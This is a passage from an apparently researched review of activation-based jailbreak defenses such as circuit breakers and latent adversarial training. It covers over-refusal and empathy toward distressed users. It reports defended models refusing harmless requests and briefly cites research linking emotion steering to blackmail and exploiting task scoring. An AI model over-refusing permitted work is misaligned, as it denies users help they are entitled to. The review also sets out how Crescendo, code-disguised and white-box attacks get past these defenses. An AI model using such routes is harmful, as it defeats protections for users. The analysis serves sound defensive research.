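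The activations could differ if they also reflected what the user had said earlier. The defense could then interrupt the answer to the violent man and let the others through, but its decision would again depend on the framing. The man could say he was looking for his brother. An emotional appeal is often a claim of this kind, about who the user is and why they need help, and the model usually cannot check it.

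Attack independence is therefore impossible for these requests, and it would also be undesirable. A model that ignored the framing would treat a frightened parent and a would-be poisoner the same way if they asked what dose of a medicine is dangerous. A good answer has to take the user's account seriously while allowing that it may be false.

Zou and colleagues illustrate a similar limit with image classification. When a model labels pictures, an attacker may want to change a label, but no label is harmful in itself, so circuit breakers have nothing to target. They also suggest using circuit breakers to protect private information. This would raise the problem again, because an address can be private in one conversation and appropriate to share in another.

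How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. A developer can set fixed rules that apply to everyone for a small set of extremely dangerous subjects, and circuit breakers suit those rules well. For stalking, fraud or self-harm, much of the difficulty is deciding which answers count as harmful, and changing the activations doesn't make that easier.

### Harms and disguises that the training misses

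The training data has to include examples even of content that is harmful for everyone. Zou and colleagues found that training on one category of harm protects against other categories mainly when they are similar to it, though they also say that developers need only cover "a well defined set" of outputs.

A Crescendo conversation about firearms may illustrate the gap. When the researchers restored its earlier turns, the probe results did not show the usual sharp fall. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the harmful examples used to train circuit breakers did not cover firearms. If so, an attacker would hardly need a clever framing, because the defense would not respond to the content even without one.

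Developers can fix such gaps by adding more examples. Defending outputs has an advantage here, because the list of serious harms probably grows more slowly than the list of possible appeals. But new technologies create new harms, and each addition risks disrupting harmless answers on nearby subjects.

A harder problem arises when the training covers the harm but the model fails to represent it in either the request or the answer. This is largely what happens with requests disguised as code. *HARC* reports that circuit breakers lowered the harmfulness of answers to CodeAttack, scored from 0 to 1, only from 0.350 to 0.277 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.392 on Qwen.

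Chua and colleagues call this an open problem. They suggest including the disguised attacks when computing the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that the directions cover the disguises a deployed model will be exposed to. This might work, but developers would again need examples of the attacks.

Another option is to combine methods, though this can make some attacks more successful. Adding direct preference optimisation to HARC reduced the CodeAttack score from 0.290 to 0.060 on Llama and from 0.340 to 0.190 on Qwen. It may have helped because preference training changes which answers the model favours without requiring a particular harmfulness signal. However, it also made persuasive prompts more successful on Qwen.

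### Does a defense have to be unbreakable?

These objections all show that some attacks will get through. A defender can reply that a defense still succeeds if it makes harmful answers slow, expensive or unreliable enough that most attackers give up or get caught.

Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of success and a defense lowers it to 2%. If the attempts are independent, the average number needed rises from 5 to 50. Many people would stop long before that, and 50 suspicious messages give the company far more opportunities to notice the account. A determined attacker would still have good odds. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

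1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. With p = 0.02 and n = 50, this comes to about 64%.

The attack success rate does not measure how much effort an attack takes. A rate of 2% could mean that 2 requests out of 100 work every time and the other 98 never do, in which case the defense does not slow down an attacker who has one of the working requests. It could also mean that every request works about once in 50 tries, which slows everyone down. Researchers would need to report how many attempts, turns or hours each success took, and few studies of circuit breakers do.

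The evidence is mixed. RR made most single-message attacks on Llama much less successful, so these attacks very likely take more effort against it. It added little protection against Crescendo, which still worked in more than half of attempts within ten turns and ten retries. Attackers who design around a defense usually do better than fixed tests suggest, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate against both public circuit-breaker models. The attack required access to the model's internals, so it mainly threatens models that anyone can download. It also defeated three models without circuit breakers, and Schwinn and Geisler stress that the weakness is not unique to this defense.

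Making attacks harder helps more against some harms than others. A fraudster who needs thousands of personalised messages has to repeat the extra work many times, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs them only once and can then share them with people who never attacked the model. The same problem arises with open models, because one person who removes the defense can publish the altered weights.

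Developers can also combine defenses so that an attacker has to beat them all. Zou and colleagues suggest using RR together with a probe that monitors the answer. If each stopped 90% of attacks and their failures were independent, only 1% would get through. But both depend on the model's activations, and the Crescendo experiment suggests that their failures would often coincide, because the answers that got past the circuit breaker also registered as mostly harmless on the probes. A strict probe that stops the answer at a single suspicious token might still catch some of them, but it would also raise more false alarms.

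A second layer is more likely to help if it relies on different information, such as a separate model that reads the whole conversation. Anthropic's system, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, is an example of how much harder this can make attacks, as testers found only one serious vulnerability in it. That system covers a few kinds of weapons, where developers can agree on what a model should never provide. Nobody has shown a comparable result for the everyday kinds of harmful help that people usually seek by appealing to pity, guilt or affection.

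## How often do defended models refuse harmless requests?

The refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests researchers use. The circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B, trained with representation rerouting (RR), refused 6.2% of one set and 38.5% of another. Without RR, the model refused 2.2% and 4% of those sets.

The lower figures come from WildChat, from which Zou and colleagues chose 500 English, non-toxic requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. They searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, and for the RR models they also used perplexity, which can reveal garbled text. Mistral refused 2.0% of the requests without RR and 3.4% with it, while the adversarially trained Mistral refused 10.6%.

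If Llama-3 received 10,000 harmless requests like these, it would refuse 220 without RR and 620 with it. The extra 400 refusals are a noticeable drawback, though most users would never see one.

The higher figures come from *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post from the research group Confirm Labs, which tested the model on OR-Bench. At those rates, the model would refuse 400 of 10,000 harmless requests without RR and 3,850 with it.

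WildChat samples ordinary user traffic, most of which is unrelated to anything dangerous. OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. A model that has started refusing harmless requests about sensitive subjects will therefore refuse a far larger share of OR-Bench than of WildChat.

Confirm Labs used a subset of OR-Bench's main collection of about 80,000 prompts, which most models rarely refuse. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety* (2025), the activations for these prompts in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B lie close to those for plainly harmless prompts. The activations for a separate "hard" subset lie closer to those for harmful prompts.

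### Which test matters more?

tbenthompson, who answered readers' comments on the Confirm Labs post, ran five models on both kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 9.0 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

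WildChat better reflects what an average user would experience. On that test, the RR model refused less than half as often as Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time. Zou and colleagues made the same comparison in defense of their method. A defender of RR could add that many OR-Bench prompts are odd, and that a developer may accept refusing some suspicious-looking requests in exchange for better security.

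However, the comparison with Claude is weaker than it looks. tbenthompson read the WildChat prompts that at least one model had refused and found that most of the refusals had little to do with harm. Claude often declined to write stories about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification. The judge, GPT-4o, also mislabeled some real answers as refusals.

RR's extra refusals were different. When asked for websites with free e-books, the original Llama-3 described Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, but the RR model refused. Adding a phrase such as "without breaking the law" to a harmless request could also make it refuse. tbenthompson concluded that RR made the model react more to words like "illegal" and less to the request as a whole. This is consistent with the jump in refusals on OR-Bench, but it can't be the full explanation, because RR also cut the success rate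 of harmful requests translated into six other languages from 19.3% to 3.5%.

The two results are compatible. In this rerun, RR raised refusals by 3.5 percentage points on WildChat and 34.5 on OR-Bench. If all the extra WildChat refusals came from prompts like those in OR-Bench, such prompts would make up about a tenth of ordinary traffic (3.5 / 34.5). This estimate is rough because the WildChat sample had only 200 requests and the difference was seven refusals.

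An average over all users also doesn't show which users are refused most often. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about crime could be refused every day, while someone who wants help with a spreadsheet never would be. OR-Bench is therefore more useful for finding a defense's side effects, and WildChat for estimating how many people they affect.

Neither test exactly reproduces a deployed service. *OR-Bench* (2024) tested its 32 models without system prompts because such prompts can make models refuse more safe requests. Commercial services commonly use system prompts, so they could refuse safe requests more often than the tested models did.

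### Garbled answers that refusal counts miss

Circuit breakers can also respond to a harmless request with nonsense. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, measured the share of answers to harmless OR-Bench prompts that were gibberish. With circuit breakers, the share was 77% on Llama-3-8B and 22.1% on Mistral-7B. With the triplet loss, a successor to RR, it was 33.6% on Mistral.

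Wertheizer and colleagues were promoting a rival defense and used their own detector for gibberish, so another team should check the 77%. They measured over-refusal on the hard subset of OR-Bench. If their gibberish figures come from the same prompts, they are not directly comparable with Confirm Labs' 38.5%. But even a much lower rate of gibberish would be a serious problem for users.

Many refusal counts would miss nonsense answers to harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* release, for example, checks for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success.

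Safety classifiers such as LlamaGuard-3 can miss over-refusal because they classify text as safe or unsafe, and a refusal is safe even when the request was harmless. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that LlamaGuard-3 usually reported less over-refusal than phrase matching did on fine-tuned Gemma models.

### How the defenses compare

*HARC* has the most useful comparison of over-refusal because it tested several defenses on the same models with the same judge. The judge also counted off-topic and content-free answers as refusals, so most garbled text should have been counted too. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests each version refused.

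| Version of the model | Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, CoCoNot | Qwen-2.5-7B, XSTest | Qwen-2.5-7B, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | 23.9 | 27.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 48.8 | 22.1 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| RepBend | 87.8 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
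| CAST | 28.3 | 26.2 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| HARC | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Models with circuit breakers refused harmless requests about as often as the undefended models did, and for Llama the difference on XSTest was about one request. However, XSTest is not an independent test of the original circuit-breaker models, because its prompts were in their retain set.

It is unclear whether this problem affects the retrained versions in the table. *HARC* says they were trained on the original data mixture, but its list of the mixture's contents doesn't mention XSTest. The CoCoNot results are better evidence because CoCoNot was not in the original retain set. Models with circuit breakers refused slightly less often on it than the original models.

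These low rates are compatible with the OR-Bench result, because the tests use different prompts and the models had different training. Circuit breakers also stopped few attacks on Qwen, so it is unsurprising that they rarely interrupted its harmless answers.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that RepBend lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3-8B to 5.46%, but the defended model refused 75.96% of harmless prompts. Because Chua and colleagues found a similar problem, it now seems less likely that their extreme rates for RepBend came from an error in their version of the code. Wertheizer and colleagues found a much smaller effect, an increase of 9.2 percentage points. RepBend is sensitive to its settings, which may explain part of the difference.

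With HARC, the 7B and 8B models refused fewer XSTest prompts than the originals, but the larger models refused more. On Llama-3.1-70B, refusals rose from 4.8% to 6.5% on XSTest and from 2.0% to 7.4% on CoCoNot. On Qwen-2.5-72B, they rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot. The last increase is more than fivefold, though the paper describes these rates as close to the original.

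### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

A model can resist attacks better by learning to recognise harm or by becoming more reluctant to answer anything suspicious, and the attack success rate (ASR) does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose a model gives every request a harmfulness score and refuses those above a threshold. Persuasive harmful requests have scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, and sensitive but harmless ones from 0.3 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.6, the model answers all the harmless requests and half of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduces the ASR from 50% to zero, but the model now refuses two-thirds of the harmless requests because it is no better at telling the two groups apart.

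On Llama, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and circuit breakers had nearly identical harmfulness scores against persuasive prompts, between 0.035 and 0.040. On the harmless requests in XSTest, circuit breakers refused 11.3%, supervised fine-tuning 23.9% and DPO 48.8%, an advantage for circuit breakers that a developer would miss by looking only at the attack results.

### Why capability tests miss the cost

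Papers on these defenses often report MMLU and MT-Bench scores as evidence that a model is still useful. MMLU is multiple-choice, and *HARC* put five worked examples before each question, a format that is unlikely to trigger refusals. Qwen with RepBend refused every XSTest prompt, yet it scored 76.3% on MMLU, compared with 76.4% for the original model, and solved 79.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

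MT-Bench is better at revealing extreme over-refusal because it requires open-ended answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's score fell from 0.824 to 0.100 with RepBend. But MT-Bench's tasks are mostly ordinary, so it can miss a model that refuses only when a subject sounds dangerous. The original RR model's score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 on the ten-point version, although its refusals on OR-Bench rose almost tenfold.

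### Why harmless requests get caught

To find the cause of over-refusal, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 everyday instructions. When applied to 100 over-refused prompts from OR-Bench, the probes tended to classify these harmless prompts as malicious. Training that pushes the activations of malicious prompts away from their original values will therefore often move those of harmless prompts like these too.

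Zhang and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully establish their claim that this overlap makes some trade-off inevitable. The probes were trained on malicious prompts and everyday instructions, so they may have learned to recognise sensitive subjects instead of harmful intent. When the researchers mapped Llama's activations to their highest-scoring words, the over-refused prompts produced both agreeable words, such as "sure", and apologetic ones, such as "unfortunately". The activations may therefore contain some information that a better defense could use to tell these prompts from malicious ones.

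### What reduces over-refusal

The best-supported way to reduce these refusals is to protect harmless answers more during training. When Chua and colleagues added a term to supervised fine-tuning that kept harmless answers close to the original model's, XSTest refusals fell from 23.9% to 6.5% on Llama and from 33.9% to 9.6% on Qwen. The change also somewhat weakened resistance to persuasion.

The choice of harmless examples in the retain set also matters. A set of everyday conversations does little to stop a model from refusing harmless questions about poisons or burglary, so developers need to include harmless questions on dangerous subjects. X-Boundary adds a loss term to protect such questions, and Llama refused less than half as many harmless requests with it as with circuit breakers.

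AnchorRep also uses borderline examples. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts differ from those of a second, frozen model, and it penalises changes on harmless and borderline prompts five times as heavily as changes on harmful ones. The borderline examples came from XSTest, so Wertheizer and colleagues used OR-Bench as their main test. Across five models, AnchorRep produced no garbled answers on OR-Bench and raised over-refusal by at most 7.7 percentage points. On another test, FalseReject, refusals rose by 12.8 points for Vicuna and fell by 8.0 points for Mistral.

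HARC takes another approach and changes only a few directions in the activations. Chua and colleagues credit this for its low over-refusal, but on Llama most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning came from preserving harmless answers. Adding the losses on the harmfulness and refusal directions lowered XSTest refusals further, from 6.5% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.6% to 2.6% on Qwen. It also made persuasive prompts less effective. Just making the model more or less cautious could not have produced both improvements, so the direction losses probably helped it separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

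Conditional steering is meant to leave harmless prompts alone, but its results depend on how well the condition works. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, Hermes 2 Pro with CAST refused 2.4% of harmless requests, but in *HARC*, CAST raised Llama's XSTest refusals from 10.9% to 28.3%. The second result may reflect a poorly set condition more than a flaw in the method. *TERM* (2026) reports that its newer method, which acts while the model answers, causes less over-refusal and gives stronger protection than seven other such defenses on three models, though its developers ran these tests themselves.

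A service could also reword harmless prompts before the model reads them. *DDOR* (2026) finds the part of a prompt that triggers a refusal and edits only that part. On OR-Bench, this fixed 40.1% of over-refusals for gpt-oss-20b and 60.6% for Qwen3-30B. Rewriting the whole prompt fixed 50.1% and 72.4%, but changed the meaning more. Either method could remove the warning signs from a harmful request, so a developer would need to repeat the jailbreak tests with the rewording switched on.

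## What happens to empathy toward distressed users?

tbenthompson, who ran the refusal tests on WildChat and OR-Bench, also wrote some harmless messages by hand to see whether the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 would refuse them. In one, the user mentioned a neighbour who dealt drugs and liked guns and explosives. The original Llama-3 offered sympathy for a worrying situation. The version with representation rerouting (RR) replied that it could not give guidance on illegal or harmful activities, although the user had not asked for any. It also refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law".

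These examples are only anecdotes. tbenthompson was looking for mistaken refusals and did not measure how often upset users would get them.

In the neighbour example, the user lost both help and sympathy, but a defense could affect one without the other. A model might refuse a harmless request because the user is upset, or answer it coldly. It might also correctly refuse a harmful request but show no compassion, or reply with nonsense.

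### Refusing a harmless request because the user is upset

The most direct evidence comes from *EmoRSS*, an October 2026 paper that tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers took 512 requests, half harmless and half harmful, from four public collections and wrote an emotional and a calm version of each without changing the request itself. For example, the user might mention a stomach knotted with anxiety in the emotional version and a stomach at ease in the calm one.

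A human evaluator and GPT-4o checked 64 of these pairs. They rated the emotional versions 2.73 points more distressed on a five-point scale and found no pair where the added wording changed the request's aim or made it harmful.

Emotional wording raised the refusal rate on 128 harmless requests from 17.2% to 21.4% for Llama and from 6.3% to 22.9% for Qwen. The Llama increase is only about five requests and could partly be chance, but the Qwen increase is about 21 requests, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

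The researchers also measured how strongly each model leaned toward refusing just before it began to answer:

M = ln( P(refusal words) / P(compliance words) ),

where the two probabilities are for the first word of the answer. Emotional wording raised M by an average of 0.73 on Llama and 3.23 on Qwen. The odds of starting with a refusal word instead of a compliance word therefore roughly doubled on Llama (e^0.73 ≈ 2.1) and rose about 25-fold on Qwen (e^3.23 ≈ 25). The models' activations moved toward refusal as well. Harmful requests showed no such consistent shift.

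In one example, Qwen wrote a story whose main character uses heroin when a calm user asked for it, but when the user mentioned powerful anxiety, it refused and suggested a healthcare professional or a support group. Some caution might be reasonable, because a story about heroin could affect an anxious reader differently. That reason applies less well to Llama, which refused to explain how to write a story involving deception once the user mentioned feeling deeply distressed.

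The comparison is between distress and stated calm. Few people say they feel calm before asking a question, and saying so might itself make a model more likely to answer, which could account for some of the difference.

The results also suggest that agitation doesn't always make models more compliant. The emotional versions expressed an unpleasant, agitated state but increased refusals, while Sun and colleagues found that steering Llama toward higher arousal reduced them. Perhaps a statement of distress leads the model to treat the user as vulnerable, which a general shift in arousal would not do.

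Neither model had circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT) or any other added defense, so ordinary safety training alone can put distressed users at a disadvantage. The study doesn't show whether these defenses would make this worse.

Representation rerouting could plausibly make a model refuse harmless messages from distressed users. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as the model's answer, so a message that merely describes something frightening might disrupt the activations before the model starts to reply. But the retain set includes many ordinary conversations, which may also protect emotional messages. No published study appears to report how often a circuit-breaker or LAT model refuses harmless requests from distressed users, and the general over-refusal rates don't separate emotional messages from calm ones.

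### Reversing the shift toward refusal

The same researchers developed a steering method to reduce these refusals. It works as follows:

1. Using only the calm requests, train a probe at each layer to tell the requests that the model refuses from those it answers. Choose the layer where the probe works best (22 on Llama and 25 on Qwen), and use the probe's weights to find the refusal direction.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. Keep the 32 features that align most closely with the refusal direction.
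3. Measure how much these features change between the calm and emotional versions of each request. Average the changes and convert them back into a single vector, v.
4. Just before the model answers a new emotional request, subtract this vector at the chosen layer:

new h = h − ρv.

The number ρ sets the strength of the subtraction. If v, the average shift in these features, is (0.2, 0.1), a strength of 1 subtracts (0.2, 0.1) and a strength of 20 subtracts (4, 2).

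At a steering strength of 1, refusals fell only from 21.4% to 18.8% on Llama and from 22.9% to 18.0% on Qwen. The researchers therefore raised the strength to 20 for Llama and 10 for Qwen, which lowered refusals to 7.3% on both. On Llama, this is far below the 17.2% for calm requests, so the stronger steering apparently also removes refusals that emotion did not cause. *EmoRSS* acknowledges that steering this strong does more than cancel the emotional shift.

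The method had little effect on safety in these tests. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero on Llama and rose from 0.5% to 2.1% on Qwen. A competing method that makes refusal words less likely reduced refusals of harmless requests even further, to 4.7% and 2.6%, but the models then complied with 31.8% and 18.2% of harmful requests. Changing the prompt raised refusals of harmless requests on Qwen to 41.2%.

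Llama kept its general ability, but Qwen lost some. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 61.5%, though its score on a summarisation test barely changed.

The harmful requests in these tests included statements of distress, but they were not emotional jailbreaks, in which the user gives distress as a reason to comply. The method weakens refusal when a message is emotional, so a developer would need to test it against such jailbreaks before using it.

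### Answering without warmth

Steering helped the models answer more requests but made some answers less empathetic, which a count of refusals would not show. Of 128 harmless emotional requests, the number answered rose from 98 to 112 on Llama and from 110 to 119 on Qwen. However, 9 of the 30 empathetic answers on Llama and 18 of the 61 on Qwen still addressed the request after steering but no longer acknowledged the user's feelings.

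A direct answer is not necessarily worse, since someone who is panicking may want practical help first. No users rated the answers, so the study doesn't show which kind users would prefer. The exact counts are also uncertain. Qwen's refusal rates on the separate collections imply 27 refusals before steering, but the researchers counted only 18 unanswered requests, which should also include replies that offered comfort but no help.

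Sun and colleagues changed the emotional tone of Llama 3.1-8B directly. They steered it along their valence axis, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A separate model rated the answers from 1 to 5. At full strength, steering toward the pleasant end raised the average rating by 0.75, and steering toward the unpleasant end lowered it by 0.73. Steering along the arousal axis changed how intense the answers were but had almost no effect on how pleasant they were.

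Changing the tone also changed how often the model refused. A moderate shift toward unpleasant raised refusals on XSTest from 8% to 55%, while an equal shift toward pleasant lowered them to 2%. Lowering arousal, which made the model refuse more harmful requests, raised XSTest refusals to as much as 86%, though at that strength many outputs were no longer normal text. Steering a model toward calm to resist emotional jailbreaks could therefore also make it refuse many harmless requests.

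According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) found a similar circular arrangement of emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. *EmoRSS* cites the same paper as showing that changing emotion-related activations can alter how often a model resorts to blackmail or exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Developers should therefore check more than tone before using emotion steering to make a model kinder.

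Warmth is also hard to separate from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, steering Llama toward unpleasantness lowered its agreement with users' political opinions from 78% to 47%. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that steering a model away from sycophancy also made its answers much less warm.

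That study tried to separate warmth from sycophancy by making their directions orthogonal, which removes any part of the warmth direction that lies along the sycophancy direction. For example, if the sycophancy direction is (1, 0), a warmth direction of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Steering toward warmth and away from sycophancy at the same time still lowered warmth. The study concluded that the model's activations for low warmth and high sycophancy have an overlap that adjusting the two directions does not remove.

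Many emotional appeals exploit a model's tendency to please, so a defense against persuasion that reduces this tendency may also make the model colder. However, RR and LAT do not target sycophancy directly, so these results don't show that either method makes a model colder.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training also makes models more sycophantic, and that its effect on refusals varied between models. On a set of medical exam questions, warmth training reduced Llama-70B's refusals from 633 to 50, while cold training raised them to 710. On Mistral-small, warmth training raised refusals from 60 to 91. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't", so they could have missed refusals in gentler language. Developers can't assume that a warmer model will be more willing to help, and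 should measure the two separately.

There appear to be no published measurements of warmth for circuit-breaker or LAT models. A model could stop acknowledging users' feelings and still do well on most of Zou and colleagues' usefulness tests. Activation capping kept models supportive in a few replayed conversations, which suggests that changing a model's activations need not make it cold, but capping works differently from both RR and LAT.

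### Refusing a harmful request without compassion

Some distressed users ask for information that a model should refuse to give, such as ways to hurt themselves. A good refusal withholds that information, responds to the person's distress and suggests where to find help.

Existing models often refuse without empathy, even with no added defense. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify how they refused. Empathy was rare overall and most common in replies about suicide and self-harm, but about 40% of refusals on those topics still described the request or its intent as wrong. Li and colleagues note that people with suicidal thoughts may already feel ashamed, and that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

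The count of empathetic refusals probably overstates how many are compassionate, because the category includes formulaic concern. Some replies to requests about violence also count as empathetic, even though they imply the user may be mentally ill, which could seem more insulting than kind.

Llama models, which researchers often use to test these defenses, tend to refuse tersely. Llama-3.1-8B gave no reason in 77% of its refusals. A defense therefore has little compassion to remove from these refusals, and researchers who test on Llama could miss a loss of compassion that would appear in a more supportive model.

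Newer commercial models are more likely to give a reason for refusing but rarely apologise. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, compared with 0% to 4% for models from early 2026. An apology is only one sign of consideration, but Li and colleagues found that other friendly features did not consistently replace it.

The wording of a refusal affects how people experience it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five kinds of reply, from direct refusal to full compliance, and measured reactions including frustration, hurt and distress. According to Li and colleagues' summary, people disliked unexplained refusals more than replies that gave safe, general information but left out details someone could act on. Such replies might also suit some distressed users, depending on the subject.

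A circuit breaker could produce an even less compassionate response than a terse refusal. If it turned the output into nonsense, a person in crisis would receive neither sympathy nor information about where to get help. A sincere user's long, emotional account of a crisis might get past the model's ordinary refusal and trip the breaker, because the model may be unable to tell that user from an attacker.

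Standard tests would not reveal this problem. Zou and colleagues designed RR to push harmful activations toward "incoherent or refusal representations", and the tests normally count either result as a stopped attack. Wertheizer and colleagues counted garbled answers only for harmless requests that looked dangerous, so it is unknown how often people in distress would receive such answers.

With LAT, the tone of a refusal probably depends a good deal on the refusals in the training data. For Sheshadri and colleagues' model, Llama-2 wrote those refusals. Apparently no one has published a test of how that model responds to someone who is suicidal or otherwise in crisis.

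*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes a related method that disturbs a model's input vectors during training and teaches it to respond with "Sorry, I can't do that". After one version of this training, Zephyr-7B refused 217 of 5,700 harmless exam questions, up from none. The questions did not involve distress, but the same reply to a frightened person would be both unhelpful and curt.

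Developers could train LAT models on refusals that acknowledge distress and suggest sources of help. For circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues mention redirecting harmful activations toward a refusal direction, but leave this for future work. They suggest displaying a message when a breaker trips, telling the user that the request counts as harmful. For requests about self-harm, a developer could instead display a supportive message with details of a crisis service. Nobody seems to have tested any of these changes with distressed users.
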